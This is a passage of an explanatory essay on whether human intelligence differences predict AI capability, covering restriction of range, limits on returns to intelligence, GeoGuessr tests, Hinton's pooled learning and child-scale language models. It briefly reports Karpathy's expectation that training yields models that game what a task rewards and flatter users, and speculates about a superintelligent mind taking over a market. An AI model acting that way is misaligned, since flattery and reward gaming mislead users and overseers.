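Sceptics also cite an older study of about 1,500 children with high IQs, which the psychologist Lewis Terman began in California in 1921. None of the children won a Nobel Prize, but two boys who had missed his cut-off, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, did. This proves little because winners are so rare. If about one in a million Americans of that generation won a science Nobel, 1,500 people with a hundred times the usual chance would produce only 0.15 winners on average.

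### Why intelligence seems to matter less among clever people

The cleverest scientists are often not the most successful. This is partly due to a statistical effect called restriction of range. When the members of a group differ little in intelligence, the correlation between intelligence and achievement shrinks, even if intelligence is as useful as ever.

Suppose the correlation between intelligence and achievement is 0.50 in the whole population. Then 25% of the variance in achievement (0.50 squared) is associated with intelligence, and the other 75% with everything else, including luck and persistence.

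Now take a group whose spread in intelligence is 40 per cent of the population's, as is roughly true of the top tenth. The 25 units shrink to 25 × 0.4², or 4, while the other 75 stay the same. Intelligence now accounts for 4 units out of 79, about 5 per cent, and the correlation is the square root of that, about 0.22. With *r* for the original correlation and *u* for the ratio of the two spreads, the general formula is

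*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

Among people in the top 1 per cent for IQ, the spread of scores is about 31 per cent of the whole population's, and the correlation between IQ and achievement falls to about 0.18. An extra IQ point still brings as much achievement, on average, as it does for anyone else.

A physics department is a selected group of this kind. Its members can be right that persistence and luck explain most of the differences among them, but this is little evidence of what a much larger difference in intelligence would do. The calculation gives the other side little support either, because it assumes a straight-line relation between intelligence and achievement and doesn't show that this relation continues past the smartest human.

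### Which other inputs limit a task

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposes asking how much intelligence adds to a particular job, rather than whether it brings power in general. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of some input. An air force with no spare planes gains little from another pilot. Likewise, more intelligence adds little to a task when something else limits it.

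Amodei lists five such limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the inherent complexity of some systems, constraints that people impose, and the laws of physics. Tasks fall into rough groups depending on which limit applies.

| Task | Main limit besides intelligence | What more intelligence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Computing time | A lot, because a computer can check the proof |
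| Choosing between theories of particle physics | Too little data from accelerators | Little until new data arrive |
| Testing a cancer drug | Time for patients to respond, and trial rules | Better candidates and better trials, but still a wait |
| Predicting a chaotic system far ahead | Rapidly growing errors | Slightly longer forecasts |
| Changing a law | Other people's consent | Better arguments, with no guarantee of agreement |

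If a ten-year research project consists of six years of thinking and four years of waiting for experiments, an infinitely fast thinker would still need four years to finish it, which is only two and a half times as fast. Even Yudkowsky, in his reply to Chollet, guesses that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster but had ordinary access to computers might make progress only fifty times faster.

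However, the four years of waiting may not be fixed. A smarter researcher might find an experiment that takes a month, or replace a study on animals with one on cells. Amodei therefore expects the other inputs to limit what intelligence can achieve severely at first and less over time, though the laws of physics will always apply.

Amodei thinks returns to intelligence are already high in one part of biology, the invention of broad new methods such as gene editing. He estimates that about one major discovery of this kind a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and that with many more talented researchers, the rate could be at least ten times higher. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Biologists had also known since the 1980s about CRISPR, the bacterial immune system behind modern gene editing, but took another 25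 years to see how to use it as a tool. Both facts have other explanations. People who have already succeeded attract funding and good students, and a missed opportunity looks obvious in hindsight. Amodei also says that some discoveries came late because the scientific community didn't support promising work, which more intelligence might not have fixed.

### Why one career says little about a machine

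Yudkowsky's main reply to Chollet is that John von Neumann's career can't show whether a mind a hundred times the size of his, running a million times faster, could take over the stock market. Von Neumann was one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, but his brain was of ordinary size and speed, so he would have had much the same career even if such a mind could take over the market. If his career is about equally likely in either case, it isn't evidence for one over the other.

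A copied model, unlike a person, could also use many skills at once. A 2025 forum post, *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, lists people who each have an ability that already looks like magic. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen has played ten opponents blindfolded, an FBI negotiator persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender over the phone, and the drug trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán kept his empire while in prison. One commenter replied that a system with all such skills would be "a completely different game".

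Other commenters pointed out that much of this has little to do with intelligence. Guzmán had suitcases of cash for bribes and a brother to run the business. Surrounded robbers often have good reason to give up. Blindfold chess comes fairly naturally to strong players. These objections to the examples are fair and support Chollet's view that circumstances matter. They don't address the point about combining abilities, because people are bad at pooling their skills. Yudkowsky cites a 1999 game in which Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, beat thousands of online players who were guided by four chess masters. One game is weak evidence, and voting may be a poor way to choose moves, but a group of a thousand people is clearly not equivalent to one mind with all their abilities.

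### Feats that only look impossible

Sceptics often reply that "intelligence isn't magic". No mind can break the laws of physics, but people may be poor judges of what those laws allow. A chimpanzee in a tree might feel safe from humans because it cannot imagine a ladder, let alone a helicopter. In *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander writes that he first felt like that chimpanzee when he watched OpenAI's model o3 play GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a photograph was taken.

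He gave o3 five increasingly difficult pictures, with the hidden location data removed. For a featureless plain near the border of Texas and New Mexico, it identified the right region, and its specific guess was about 110 miles off. It correctly placed a photograph of rocks and a home-made flag within 8 kilometres of Gorak Shep in Nepal. It guessed Ohio for a student's bedroom in California and failed to locate a close-up of a lawn. The last picture was a rectangle of brown water, and the correct answer, the Mekong, was o3's fourth guess.

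Alexander reported in *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* (Astral Codex Ten) that readers who ran their own tests of the model's ability to locate photos had mixed results. It did best at tourist spots and placed one picture of Illinois in Japan. Trevor Rainbolt, a human player, has identified a country from a picture of plain blue sky, though his highlight videos leave out the misses. On one benchmark, the best models were only about level with professionals. Alexander answered that if Rainbolt is really that good, people who didn't expect this of a human should expect even bigger surprises from a superintelligence.

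Later tests suggest that skill at geolocation does not simply follow from general intelligence, since newer models did worse than o3. Sean Goedecke, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* (2026), tested models on 200 photographs. With a simple request, o3's median error was 83 kilometres. With the elaborate instructions that Alexander had used, it was slightly worse, at 102. The newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 missed by 163 and 157 kilometres. One of Alexander's readers suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on similar puzzles, since they are hard to solve and easy to check.

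The model also used clues that people can understand, such as vegetation, rock and the colour of the sky. The example is good evidence that people who say "nobody could do that" often mean "I couldn't do that", but it is much weaker evidence that there are more such surprising abilities beyond those of the best human players.

### Which human limits a machine would share

Some of the reasons geniuses don't rule the world apply only to people. Cegłowski's roommate lacked ambition, but developers train models to complete tasks and users choose the tasks. Von Neumann could not enlarge his brain or work in a thousand laboratories at once. Other reasons would apply to any mind. Biology experiments must wait for cells to grow, particle physicists need data, and a plan that needs other people's money, equipment or consent fails if they refuse. The sceptics therefore have a good argument against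 inferring "far more powerful" from "far more intelligent" without explaining how the machine would get the time, data and cooperation it needs, but they don't have an argument for a ceiling at or near the human level.

A machine also might not have to win resources as an ambitious person does, because its owners might give them to it. The system Amodei imagines starts with internet access and can order materials and direct experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. But they also describe a constant temptation to let AI carry out larger tasks from start to finish.

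## The case that a model trained on the web should not be compared with a person

People who argue from Einstein's brain and people who argue from Feynman's test score both assume that a machine should be compared with an intelligent person. A reference class is the set of cases a forecaster bases a prediction on. An insurer who wants to know how often a new driver will crash looks at other new drivers, because data on taxi drivers would give the wrong answer. Several well-known researchers think both earlier arguments rely on the wrong reference class, because a model trained on the web is not like a person, whether clever or dull. Some of these researchers expect less from such models than talk of superintelligence suggests, while others expect something less familiar and possibly more powerful.

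### Models as libraries and markets

The best-known case for expecting less of large AI models is a 2025 essay in *Science*, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. In it, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that a large model belongs with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies rather than with minds.

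Their argument begins with the tools people use to learn from one another, such as speech, writing, print and internet search. Shalizi, who signs his website CRS (2025), calls a technology cultural there if it changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, as printing did. Markets and bureaucracies go further and condense what millions of people know into a form that others can act on. When a harvest fails, the price of flour rises, and a baker on another continent uses less of it without hearing about the harvest. The price carries almost no information about the harvest except what the baker needs.

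On this view, a language model condenses a huge amount of writing, roughly as a price condenses information about goods. It loses a lot of detail but lets people do new things with what remains, such as turning ornate prose into plain language. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants and the judgments of workers who rated the model's answers. Using a chatbot feels like talking to somebody because people have always passed on knowledge through invented characters such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors of these characters.

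People can observe a changing world, revise their beliefs and set themselves new goals, which a library can't do. Cultural technologies would be useless without people who have these abilities, since somebody has to discover a thing before anyone can copy it. Farrell and colleagues say that making the same kind of model larger will not give it these abilities. If they are right, asking whether a model is more intelligent than Einstein is like asking whether the British Library is more intelligent than him. Farrell and Shalizi repeated the point in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they called it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

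AI could still have large effects. Farrell and colleagues note that advances in printing played an important part in the French Revolution, and they think their comparison makes the potential impact of AI look greater. On superintelligence, Farrell writes that the cultural view "pushes Singularity thinking to one side" (quoted in New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies*, 2025). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes explosively fast.

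The comparison with a library fits pretraining much better than reinforcement learning, which adds information that no person wrote down. Unlike a library, an AI can also prove theorems. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that in May 2026 an AI proved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply.

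Farrell and colleagues can explain part of this, because they expected models to reveal connections between fields that no single reader would notice. They also accept that an artificial system could in principle have the abilities of an agent. Their claim therefore applies to one type of system, and it weakens as developers add more training by trial and error and give models longer tasks to do alone. Putting a model in the same category as a market also doesn't limit what it can do, since a market can coordinate supply chains that no planner could, even though it isn't an agent.

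### One skill as a guide to another

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, is sympathetic to the cultural view but makes a separate argument about tests in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. A test score is useful because it helps predict performance on tasks that weren't on the test. An employer can safely assume that an applicant who passed a hard mathematics exam can add up a bill, because in people one skill often predicts similar skills. Mitchell argues that this isn't true of AI systems, so a high score doesn't justify the same assumption. Researchers can test her claim statistically, but her evidence is a set of particular failures.

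Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't matter. A model that subtracts the five small ones gets 185. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with such details added.

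Examiners testing people also assume that no candidate has memorised much of the internet. OpenAI's GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and far worse on later ones. Other systems get the right answer for the wrong reason. A network that classified photographs of skin marks was more likely to call a mark malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers often appeared in the photographs of malignant marks.

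Mitchell concludes that benchmark scores are a poor guide to what AI will do at work. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists.

The kiwi result is weaker evidence than it was, because the models tested are now several generations old. And if we can infer little from a model's success at one task about how it will do on similar tasks, the same is true of its failures. A model that miscounts kiwis may still be excellent at research mathematics. Mitchell's argument therefore counts against confident pessimism about models as well as confident optimism.

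### Animals and ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, also rejects the comparison with people, but he doesn't conclude that models will achieve less. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), he gives the example of a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within an hour. It could not learn this from scratch by moving its muscles at random. Evolution had already set up much of its brain through its DNA. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they train a model to imitate a huge number of documents instead. Karpathy calls this pretraining "our crappy evolution" and the resulting models ghosts, because they are imperfect replicas of what people have written.

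In *The space of minds*, Karpathy describes a large space of possible intelligences in which all animals, including humans, occupy one small region. He thinks the most important difference between animals and models is the pressure that shaped them. Animals had to keep a body alive in a dangerous world and deal with allies and rivals, which gave them fear, curiosity and a good sense of what others are thinking. Developers train models to predict text, then to score well on set tasks, and increasingly to please users. He expects this training to produce models that guess what a task rewards and flatter their users.

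Karpathy explains the unevenness of models' abilities in the same way. An animal that fails at any of the many tasks it faces may die, so he argues that evolution removes gaps in ability, whereas a model isn't discarded because it can't count the letters in "strawberry". This overstates the contrast. Evolution leaves large gaps where a species rarely meets a problem, which is why moths circle lamps, and developers tend to fix the failures that embarrass them. Karpathy's explanation is an interpretation, and he has no experiment that separates the effect of these pressures from that of other differences, such as the model's architecture.

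He thinks developers may gradually make ghosts more like animals, but that ghosts may also stay permanently different from animals, as planes are from birds, and still be "properly world-altering".

Using differences between people to predict machine intelligence could fail in the same way as using differences between birds to predict planes. A falcon flies much faster than a sparrow, but nobody could have used that difference to predict how fast a jet would fly, or that it couldn't land on a branch. Engineers can compare birds and planes because the theory of lift and drag applies to both, but nobody has an equally practical theory of intelligence.

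### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton expects machines to become much more intelligent than people, mainly because digital systems can share what they learn. Hinton (2023) points out in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that a digital computer keeps the program separate from the hardware, so thousands of machines can run the same model. But the connections in a person's brain work only with that person's neurons. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge dies with the hardware.

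Identical copies can learn together. Suppose *K* copies start with the same connection strengths *w*, and each reads different text. Copy number *k* computes a small change, Δₖ, that would improve its predictions on its own text. Every copy then changes its strengths to

*w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K) / *K*.

The copies are still identical afterwards, and each has learned from everything that the others read.

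People have to put what they know into words to share it. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports Hinton's example of teaching someone quantum mechanics, which is long and painful. In a Hobart lecture summarized in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he said that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information, while two copies of a model can share a billion bits, ten million times as much. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he put the amount copies can share at about a trillion bits for a model with a trillion connections.

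Hinton thinks this helps to explain how chatbots hold so much knowledge in so few connections. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Fortune (2023) reported his estimate that the model behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion, but that GPT-4 had "hundreds of times more" knowledge than any one person. In an interview that Digital Scholarship quotes, he said this suggests "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". By the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in 2025, he was saying that chatbots had thousands of times more knowledge than a person. If a model has 1 per cent of a brain's connections and a thousand times the knowledge, each connection holds 100,000 times as much.

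That figure is very rough, because OpenAI hasn't published the size of its recent models and nobody has a unit for knowledge. Brains also use their connections for seeing, walking and much else that a quiz wouldn't test.

Counting bits also exaggerates the copies' advantage in sharing. Yujun Lin and colleagues found in 2017 that 99.9 per cent of what machines exchanged in this kind of training was redundant. Correcting for this reduces Hinton's ten million to ten thousand, which would still give copies a very large advantage.

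Developers already train copies of a model on many machines and pool what the copies learn, which helps to explain what the finished model has learned. Once the model is in use, its connection strengths normally stay fixed, so when one copy solves a problem for a user, the other copies don't learn from it.

Hinton thinks models are alien in some respects, but he says they understand language in much the same way as people do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, disagrees. Lichtenberg quotes his reply that developers are creating "interactive fiction" that predicts the language of real beings. Hinton also uses human differences to describe how far ahead a superintelligence would be. In the Hobart lecture, he compared the gap to the one between an adult and a three-year-old, or something larger. His argument about copies doesn't support any particular size of gap.

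### Which digital advantages people also have

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems that grow with computing power. People differ from one another in only some of them.

| Advantage | What it allows | Counterpart among human differences |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books in seconds | Yes: a fast reader may be twice as fast as an average one |
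| Internal processing speed | Thinking faster, or along many lines at once | Partly: people differ in speed, but nobody can add parallel lines of thought |
| Working memory and memorisation | Keeping long texts in view and memorising large parts of the internet | Yes: most adults can repeat between five and nine digits |
| Independence from particular hardware | Moving to a faster or more efficient computer | None |
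| Exact copying | Duplicating, pausing and restoring everything a system has learned | None: identical twins share genes but not memories |
| Sharing experience | Replaying another copy's experience or pooling what copies learn | Only teaching and conversation |

Intelligence tests measure mental speed and working memory, so psychologists have evidence about how much these help people. But the evidence covers too small a range to show what happens when a machine thinks a thousand times faster than a person, though it might show what happens when one person thinks a third faster than another.

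People can't move to a better brain or make exact copies of themselves, so studies of clever people provide no evidence about either ability. Print and large organisations are a better guide to the effects of copying and sharing. Printing made books cheap to copy, and companies train thousands of engineers to the same standard. So the history that Farrell and colleagues recommend is useful even to someone who shares Hinton's expectations.

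Digital systems also have disadvantages. They could be less energy-efficient than analog hardware such as the brain. Genewein and colleagues also cite Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist who argues that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can take in and express so little. A machine that can exchange data freely may never need such abstractions and so may not develop them. Sharing experience has limits too, because watching a recording of someone else's decisions may not reveal what caused what.

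### Advanced AI as a society of agents

If developers can copy a model cheaply, it may be a mistake to compare a single machine with a single person. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They doubt that collectives of AI systems would stop near the human level, and they describe three forms that societies of superintelligent systems might take. The first is a large group of near-identical copies that constantly share knowledge. The second is more like a market, in which diverse specialists compete and trade. The third, which co-author Marcus Hutter explored in 2012, is a purely computational virtual world that digital intelligences inhabit and keep improving.

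Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the idea of a market of specialists in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They suggest that general intelligence might first appear as a patchwork of agents with different skills and tools that pass work to one another, although no single agent is generally intelligent. The *Science* essay also proposed "society-like" groups of models that debate one another. Evans, who co-wrote it, later worked with Junsol Kim and colleagues on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), which found something like a debate inside single models. Models trained to reason raised questions, changed perspective and disagreed with themselves more than ordinary chat models did when working through a problem.

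Adding agents doesn't always improve performance. Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). On a financial task that the agents could split into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 81 per cent better than one agent. On tasks in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than one agent.

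The benefit of extra copies also depends on whether anyone can check the answers. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a one in a thousand chance of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent, and a proof checker can identify any correct proof.

Without a checker, the group has to vote or average, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If each of *n* estimates has variance σ² and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of their average is

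σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

With ρ at 0.5, a million copies only halve the variance, and two copies already give half of that reduction. A million copies of a good scientist might therefore be extraordinarily productive in mathematics but little better than a few copies at judging a company's strategy. Using different models would lower ρ, which is one reason to prefer them to identical copies.

### Several reference classes at once

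Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends using more than one comparison. In *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts from 2022, he argued that future systems would differ in kind from current ones, so forecasters shouldn't simply extrapolate from current machine learning. He proposed that they also consider humans and an ideal optimiser, a hypothetical system that pursues its objective as effectively as possible. Forecasters can use current systems to notice strange failures on unfamiliar inputs, and humans to identify abilities that machines might gain later. They can use the ideal optimiser to see that a capable system might score well in ways its designers never intended.

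In a 2023 forecast of language models in 2030, Steinhardt also estimated that copies of a model could together do the equivalent of 2,500 years of human learning in a day. This assumes that roughly a million copies run at once and pool what they learn, as Hinton describes. Studies of gifted people would not have led Steinhardt to this number, but it could be badly wrong if the copies learn much the same things. Genewein and colleagues advise forecasters to keep several quantitative models and revise them often.

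The comparisons are most useful where they disagree, such as on whether a very capable system would still fail at simple tasks. The comparison with a person suggests that it wouldn't, since a great physicist can count. Current models suggest that it might, and so do organisations, since a hospital can be excellent at surgery but bad at answering the telephone. This disagreement gives a forecaster reason to look for evidence about uneven abilities instead of assuming that the unevenness will disappear.

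If differences between people are no guide to machines, we can't use Einstein's achievements to predict a superintelligence or Sidis's clerical jobs to rule one out. Farrell and colleagues still need to show that larger models won't become agents, and Hinton still needs to show that pooled learning produces better thinking as well as more knowledge.

Karpathy's comparison of AI models to ghosts doesn't give a timetable for AI progress either. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Patel asked him why he thought AI agents would need ten years to work like employees, rather than one year or fifty. Karpathy answered that he was relying on intuition from about 15 years of watching people make predictions about AI and how they turned out.

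## How learning differs between people and models

Language models, which Karpathy calls ghosts, learn from documents and need far more of them than anyone could read. This matters when comparing their test scores with people's, because a test-taker may score high either by learning quickly or by having had an enormous amount of practice.

### Words heard and words read

The usual estimate of how much language a child encounters comes from BabyLM, a yearly competition in which researchers train language models on roughly that amount. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), by the organisers Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, puts a child's intake at two to seven million words a year. Over twelve years, that comes to 24 to 84 million words, which the organisers round up to 100 million. The estimate is loose, and *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a paper about small models that write stories, extrapolates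 from the same study to get between 100 million and a billion words by age 13.

Many developers no longer say how much text they train on, but Alibaba reported training Qwen3, a family of models from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 27 trillion words. Dividing by 100 million gives a ratio of 270,000. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 200,000 years to read it all. The BabyLM organisers gave a smaller gap of three or four orders of magnitude, but they were describing older models, and training sets have grown since. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) reports that FineWeb, a public collection of cleaned web pages, alone holds 18.5 trillion tokens.

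The person and the model in this ratio have learned different things, so it doesn't show that a person learns 270,000 times as well. A 13-year-old can't explain contract law or translate between a hundred languages, while a model trained on 36 trillion tokens can do a fair amount of both. A fair test would measure how much data each needs to learn the same thing, and the result would depend heavily on what that thing is.

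### What children get besides words

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) treats any comparison of words with tokens as illustrative only, partly because children also see, move and talk with other people. Vision makes the biggest difference to the count. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated from them that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, so two eyes have delivered

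2 × 10⁷ bits per second × 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bits,

which is about 144 trillion bytes. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, come to the same figure. Counted in bytes, then, a four-year-old has had as much experience as the model.

Counting bytes overstates how much data a child learns from, because most of what a toddler sees is the same few rooms. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, an online essay ("FOOM" is slang for runaway self-improvement), tries to count something closer to tokens. Its author guesses that the senses could easily supply a couple of orders of magnitude more data than speech and text. That would reduce the gap from a factor of 270,000 to about 2,700.

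Sight probably explains much of what children know about objects, such as that a cup falls when pushed off a table. But it can't explain how they learn language from so few words, because children born blind also learn to speak fluently, although some start later.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no BabyLM entry trained on images as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models, and that no entry trained with feedback from a larger "teacher" model beat the text-only entries. This is only weak evidence that sight and correction don't matter, because few teams entered and a captioned photograph is a poor substitute for a room that a child can crawl around. A child also chooses much of her own experience, by pointing at things and asking what they are.

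### What evolution supplies

People also start with whatever evolution has built into them. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries two bits, which means the whole genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. Storing even one bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 16,000 times the genome's capacity.

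The genome therefore can't contain a trained network the way a model's file does. It can contain a plan for growing one, including the types of neuron, which regions connect to which, what feels good or frightening, and how connections change with experience. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* contrasts the brain's thousands of types of neuron with the handful of components in a transformer, the standard design for language models. Evolution did something more like writing the program that trains a language model than like pretraining. A small plan can still make an enormous difference. The training program is tiny compared with the finished model, but a better program can get more out of the same text.

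In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the OpenAI co-founder, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, proposed to Patel that the age of a skill can help show how much of people's advantage comes from this plan. Animals have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution may have given people a lot of help with both. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but she already has excellent eyesight when she starts. Sutskever thinks he could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five, though he had spent most of his life in his parents' house.

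Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. Sutskever argues that if people still learn them from far fewer examples than models need, people probably have a better general method of learning. He also includes language, but that example is less convincing because people have been speaking long enough for evolution to have shaped how they learn to speak. Writing is a better example because it is more recent than speech. *Reading Without a Reader* dates the earliest accounting marks to around 3300 BCE, and every child still has to be taught to read.

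A recently invented skill can still use abilities that evolved earlier. Reading depends on sight and speech, and programming may depend on the abilities people use to plan a journey or follow a recipe. The age of a skill therefore limits how much evolution could have contributed to it directly, but we can't infer from its age how much evolution contributed through those older abilities.

Sutskever takes human learning as proof that a machine could learn as efficiently. He says one possible obstacle is that neurons may do more computation than people think.

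### How far the gap has narrowed

Researchers have closed much of the gap for grammar. The winning models in the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, learned from at most 100 million words and did better on the organisers' tests than Llama 2, which Meta had trained on trillions. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries in the third competition were about level with a Llama model of 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair.

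The small models did worse on other tests. They scored below humans on a set of language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On a test of everyday knowledge, they scored only a little above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also could not reliably learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the internal mechanisms for this appear only after a model has trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The researchers also let models train on the same text up to ten times, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

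Many teams tried giving their models easy text before hard text, as schools do, and it mostly didn't help. Varied text may matter more for some purposes. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on 100,000 words predicted new speech better when those words came from more children's homes, though the models' grammar showed no clear trend.

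Children also learn in a different pattern. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used parents' repeated reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the log-odds that a child says a given word equal the child's ability minus the word's difficulty, and ability grows with age *t* as

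ability = constant + κ log *t*.

If every hour of listening counted equally, κ would be 1. Frank's estimates for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. A child's age rises by a tenth between 20 and 22 months. Over those two months, the odds of the child saying a given word would rise by 10 per cent if κ were 1, but by a factor of about 2.7 if κ were 10.6. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and use it the next day.

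Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as many as a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ was close to 1 and varied much less than the children's, which had a standard deviation of between 3.2 and 6.6. So people differ a lot in how quickly their learning improves, at least at this age.

The cause is less clear. Toddlers process speech faster and remember more of it as their brains mature, and they also use words they already know to work out new ones. Only the use of known words is learning to learn. Parents' reports may also partly reflect how talkative a child has become.

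Developers are running short of text, so they have a practical reason to make models learn more from less. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by 3 per cent a year while the computation used for pretraining quadruples. They asked how much a model could learn from a fixed 200 million tokens if computation were unlimited. Their best method repeats the text many times, penalises large weights far more heavily than usual to keep the model from memorising it, and averages the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to reach the same result.

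Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, raised the saving to about 12.9 times on 100 million tokens by training a population of models that learned from one another over 960 passes through the text. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, worked out how to choose the settings for such training runs in advance, so that extra computation keeps helping. On the same amount of text, they reduced perplexity from about 28.5 with an earlier recipe to 24.5, a fall of 14 per cent. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between.

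If a 12.9-fold gain in data efficiency carried over to the largest models, which nobody has shown, the ratio of 270,000 would fall to about 21,000. The new methods also use more computation to get by with less data, going over the same pages hundreds of times. That suits a company with a large data centre, but it isn't evidence that machines have begun to learn as children do. Genewein and colleagues think developers may instead get round the shortage of text by training models on experience the models generate themselves, in simulations and in the real world.

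### Memory, recall and thinking time

Unlike a model's fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a healthy brain's connections keep changing for life, and people differ in how quickly they learn. The closest human case to fixed weights is Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form lasting new memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953. Two years later he had an IQ of 112, which shows that a person can score well on an intelligence test while being almost unable to learn new facts. The parallel isn't exact, because he could still improve at physical skills such as tracing a shape in a mirror.

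A model's context window is the text it can take into account at once while answering. The human counterpart is working memory, which holds only a handful of items. People who can hold more tend to do better on reasoning tests. Some models have context windows of a million tokens, enough for the whole of *War and Peace*, but nobody thinks this makes them a hundred thousand times better at reasoning. A model can consult text in its context window without having worked out how the parts fit together, so we can't use the correlation found in people to estimate how much a larger context window would improve a model's reasoning.

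Models also recall an immense amount of what they read in training. People vary in how much they recall too, but by less than one might expect. Marc Brysbaert and colleagues estimated in 2016 that the average 20-year-old American knows 42,000 words, counting "run" and "running" as one. Someone near the bottom of the range knows 27,000, and someone near the top knows 52,000, less than twice as many. Intelligence tests include vocabulary questions because people of the same age and background have heard many of the same words, so the one who knows more of them has probably learned faster. A model knows nearly every word in the dictionary, but it has read the dictionary and millions of pages that use those words, so its large vocabulary isn't the same evidence of fast learning.

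Finally, a model can do more computation before it answers. People can also think for longer, and they differ in speed and persistence, but everyone gets tired and has other things to do. A mathematician who spends a week on a hard problem usually gets better at mathematics even if she doesn't solve it, but a model that spends the equivalent of a year on it doesn't improve unless its developer trains it on the attempt.

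### Continual learning in late 2026

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after the main training ends. In late 2026, developers still mostly release models with fixed weights and work around this limitation. An AI agent can save notes to a file and read them at the start of its next task. Software can search old conversations and put the relevant parts into the context window. A company can train its own copy of a model on its records. Developers also include new material when they train the next model, which may be only a few months away.

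Notes work well for facts and simple preferences, such as which supplier a customer dislikes, but less well for skills. Reading excellent notes on playing the violin isn't enough to be able to play it.

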